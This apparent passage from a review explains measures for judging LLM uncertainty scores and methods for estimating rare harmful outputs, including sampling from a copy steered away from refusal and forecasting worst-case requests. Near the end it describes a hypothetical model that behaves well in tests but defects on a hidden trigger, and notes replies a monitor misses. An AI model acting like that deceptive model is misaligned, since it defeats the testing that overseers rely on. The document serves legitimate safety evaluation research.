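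Expected cost has other weaknesses. It applies to one threshold and one mix of cases, and a few severe failures can dominate it. If A had happened to catch two more of the ten, the cost would have been $200,000 lower. Expected cost also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt.

Costs can also enter the uncertainty score itself. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, start from the standard result in decision theory that one should withhold an answer when its expected cost exceeds the cost of withholding it. The ideal score is then

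u = Σ (probability of each possible truth × cost of the answer if that is the truth)

Suppose a model recommends a dose of 10 mg and gives it a probability of 0.9. For one patient the remaining 0.1 is on 12 mg, and for another it is on 1 mg. The entropy is 0.33 in both cases. If giving 10 mg costs $10 when 12 mg was right and $100,000 when 1 mg was right, the expected costs are $1 and $10,000. To use expected cost as a score, the operator needs a cost for every pair of answers and calibrated probabilities from the model. When all wrong answers cost the same, the expected cost is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the chosen meaning, which favours scores that group answers by meaning over scores based on exact strings.

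### Risk and coverage

For a system that can decline to answer, expected cost has a long history. Estienne and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, which charged one price for a wrong answer and another for a rejected character. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a withheld one costs γ, the cost per case is

cost = coverage × risk + (1 − coverage) × γ

The alarm in the first section reduced coverage to 88.6% and left four wrong answers in 1,000 cases, so the cost with the alarm is 0.004 + 0.114γ, compared with 0.02 without it. The alarm lowers the cost if γ is below 0.14, that is, if withholding an answer does less than about a seventh as much damage as giving a wrong one.

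Researchers who don't want to fix γ draw a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered. The system withholds the most suspicious answers first. For the seven cases from the section on AUC, with three failures, the curve has these points:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among them | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
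| Risk (wrong / given) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Wrong / all seven | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk across coverage levels, about 0.25 here, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.14, because at high coverage the system has to give some wrong answers. Subtracting this minimum gives the excess AURC, 0.11. Unlike AUC, AURC improves when the model gets more answers right, so it measures the model and its uncertainty score together.

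AURC gives a lot of weight to confident wrong answers. A wrong answer raises the risk at every coverage level at which the system gives it, most of all when there are few other answers to dilute it. Among 1,000 answers, an error ranked first by confidence adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) sets out requirements for measures that average over thresholds and finds that no existing measure, including AURC, meets them. It proposes AUGRC, the area under a "generalised" risk curve, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of cases, as in the last row of the table. An error ranked first then counts only about twice as much as one ranked 500th. The paper also suggests a partial AUGRC for applications in which some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant.

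AUGRC doesn't account for severity, though. Write e for the model's error rate. Averaging the generalised risk over all levels of coverage gives

AUGRC = e × (1 − e) × (1 − AUC) + e²/2

If several uncertainty scores are computed for the same answers from one model, e is the same for all of them, and AUGRC ranks the scores exactly as AUC does. AUGRC still counts the deleted database as much as a wrong date. A measure that distinguished them would have to add up the costs of the wrong answers instead of counting the answers. AURC has the same limitation, although it can rank the scores differently from AUC.

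### A good AUC without a usable threshold

A hospital might accept a system that declines half of all questions, provided that at most 5% of its answers are wrong. Whether a score can meet this requirement depends on how many of the most confident answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly. The semantic entropy is 0 for 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The other 10 correct answers have higher entropy, and the other 40 wrong answers have higher entropy still. The AUC is 0.88, but any threshold that accepts the 40 correct answers with entropy 0 also accepts the 10 wrong ones, so the lowest possible error rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%.

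*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, an open-ended set of medical questions. For each model, it split each dataset into 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. It compared three scores based on entropy or likelihood with an accuracy probe, and combined each score with the probe using logistic regression.

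To measure how well a system keeps to a stated error rate, they picked targets between 5% and 30%. For each target, they chose the threshold that answered the most questions while staying within the target on the 150 calibration questions. They then averaged the gap between the target and the error rate on the test questions. These are some of the results for semantic entropy, first alone and then combined with the probe:

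| Model and questions | AUC | Excess AURC | Average gap from target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 0.811 / 0.791 | 0.132 / 0.114 | 7.1 / 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.170 / 0.138 | 21.5 / 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.884 / 0.863 | 0.045 / 0.055 | 4.1 / 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.844 / 0.910 | 0.094 / 0.046 | 4.5 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 0.717 / 0.722 | 0.210 / 0.202 | 19.7 / 38.9 |

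The first row is the clearest example. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.811, but it could not bring Ministral's error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the AUC slightly but reduced the error rate among the most confident answers, so the system followed strict targets more closely. In the last row, the AUC barely changed, but the gap nearly doubled.

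Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but this is true mainly of sequence likelihood and the semantic entropy probe, the two scores that need less computation. Across models and datasets, the addition raised their AUC in 19 of 24 comparisons and narrowed the gap in 16. For semantic entropy itself, it raised the AUC and narrowed the gap in only 5 of 12 comparisons each. With 150 test questions, the AUCs have standard errors of around 0.04, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The gaps are also hard to interpret where a threshold withholds every answer, because the researchers then substitute the model's full error rate. That happened often on MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the answers right.

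The results therefore establish that a developer can use a model's risk-coverage curve, but not its AUC, to tell whether a strict error target is achievable. They don't show that a probe will fix a particular system.

### Averaging over unknown prices

Two proposals from 2026 try to summarise a score's usefulness in one number without setting a fixed penalty for withholding an answer. Unlike AURC, both measures depend on the stated confidence values as well as their ranking.

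ECUASₙ, the measure by Estienne and colleagues, uses the cost formula above and assumes that the user withholds an answer whenever its uncertainty u is greater than γ. It then averages the cost over all values of γ from 0 to 1, with weights set by the parameter n. With n = 0, each γ gets a weight of 1/γ, which emphasises situations where withholding has a low cost compared with an error. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting for high stakes.

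1. For every γ below u, the user withholds the answer and pays γ. Multiplied by the weight 1/γ, this is 1, so this range contributes u.
2. For every γ above u, the user accepts the answer. A correct answer costs nothing. A wrong one costs 1, and adding up the weights from u to 1 gives ln(1/u).

A correct answer thus costs u, and a wrong one costs u + ln(1/u). The table compares this with n = 1, which weights all prices equally:

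| Answer | Cost with n = 0 | Cost with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, u = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Wrong, u = 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, u = 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.90 |
| Wrong, u = 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

With n = 0, the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, while with n = 1 it never exceeds 2.

Estienne and colleagues tested the measure on 455 TriviaQA questions after checking the answers by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sequence probability and stated confidence had almost the same AURC (0.025 and 0.024), but with n = 0 sequence probability was far better, at 0.27 against 0.46. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequence probability was better with n = 0 (0.21 against 0.50), but stated confidence was slightly better with n = 1 (0.113 against 0.121). The measure avoids a fixed penalty for withholding an answer, but somebody still has to choose how much weight each possible penalty gets. It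 also assumes that the user treats u as a probability. Estienne and colleagues say it may not be appropriate for an operator who sets the threshold from labelled cases.

The other proposal is EURO, or "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", from Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*. The user sets a risk level r between 0 and 1 and trusts an answer only if its confidence is above r. The score is

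EURO = [(1 − r) × correct answers trusted + r × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − r) × all correct answers + r × all wrong answers]

EURO is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that leads the user to trust only wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. At r = 0.5, EURO is 1. At r = 0.9, the user trusts nothing, and EURO is 0.9. A useless confidence estimate of 0.5 for every answer also gets 0.9 there, because the user again trusts nothing. A system that withholds every answer gets closer to a perfect score as the risk level rises.

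Averaged over six language models and over risk levels above two thirds, the models' own token probabilities had a EURO of 0.54 on a multiple-choice exam and 0.80 on calls to software tools, while estimators trained on activations had 0.80 and 0.88. On summaries of scientific papers, every method scored 0.92. Withholding every summary would also score about 0.92 if roughly 30% of the summaries were correct, so a good score at these risk levels may not mean that anyone could use the summaries.

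EURO has a single reward, r, for withholding a wrong answer, so within one task it counts a wrong date and a deleted database equally. The experiments with ECUASₙ also gave every error the same penalty. An evaluator could compute either measure separately for tasks with different stakes. If a wrong answer were 1,000 times as bad as a withheld correct one, r would be about 0.999.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

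None of these measures can count a failure that never occurs in the test data. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 cases. It would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million daily cases.

Repeated sampling exposes some of these failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable reply to each request, a judge model classified 1.6% of the replies as harmful. When Llama answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one reply that the judge classified as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these results could come from mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one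 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

#### Sampling from a less safe copy

Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes too much compute for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample from a copy of the model whose activations are steered away from refusal, so that it often produces harmful replies. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

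For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimated rate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Naive sampling would need tens of thousands of replies for a comparable estimate. In the experiments, the estimates matched those from naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm, and a copy that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the steering doesn't bring out, 500 samples will usually miss it. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request, and harmless-looking rewrites changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

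The same weights could estimate how often the model gives a harmful reply that the monitor misses, by counting only those replies. The uncertainty score would have to come from running the original model on each reply, because steering changes the activations and probabilities that most scores use.

#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst request will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows a given behaviour. They found that −ln p for the worst request falls roughly as a power of the number of requests, n. They fit this relation to the ten highest values of p in the test and extrapolate it to the size of the deployment.

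Suppose the worst of 100 requests has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the forecast is:

| Requests | Worst p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Even if the behaviour never appears in a test, a developer could still use the results to predict that some request in a large deployment will produce it fairly often.

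They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave accurate forecasts.

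The method assumes that the requests in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test requests already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which would break the first assumption. Nobody has checked the forecasts against a deployment of billions of requests, because finding the true answer would take too much computation.

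#### Estimating without an example

The most ambitious proposal is the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The group is partly concerned with models that deliberately behave well in tests. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the group's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never produce an input that convinces the model of this, but analyzing its internals might reveal that such an input exists.

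A later post, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, describes a catastrophe detector that goes off only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

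The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The proposal also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, which the group says it doesn't yet know how to build, and a distribution of inputs that includes the dangerous ones. A model that responds to a trigger its testers can't construct could still go undetected.

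So far the work is mostly theoretical. According to the original proposal, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods on small transformers with one to four layers, and the later post reports progress on simple mathematical cases such as intersections of random half-spaces. A company that needs a risk estimate for a large model today would have to use one of the sampling methods.

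### When AUC is still the better choice

A defender of AUC can object that severity is much harder to label than correctness. The same text giving a wrong drug dose is harmless in a novel but may be fatal on a hospital ward. Two careful reviewers who see only the text could put it in different severity classes without either making a mistake.

Prices are even easier to dispute, and a developer could choose them to suit a method. In the example with two alarms, the seller of alarm A could make it come out ahead by setting the cost of a severe failure at $500. AUC leaves no such choice because it counts all failures equally, but this amounts to giving every failure the same price, which is seldom plausible. Publishing the break-even price, such as the $660 above, would let readers apply their own figures.

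These objections are strongest early in research, when somebody wants to know whether a new uncertainty score works at all. The test questions usually contain no severe failures to label, and a few hundred ordinary errors give a much steadier estimate than ten severe ones. AUC is a reasonable way to compare scores at this stage, provided that they are computed on the same answers. Estienne and colleagues warn that comparing AUCs for systems that gave different answers is like comparing them on different datasets, since one system's errors may be easier to detect.

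Using AUC even as an early filter can discard a detector that an operator would want. A detector that catches every deleted database but performs at chance on all other failures has an AUC of 0.505 if deleted databases make up 1% of failures. It would come last in almost any comparison of general-purpose scores, although it catches the most damaging failure.
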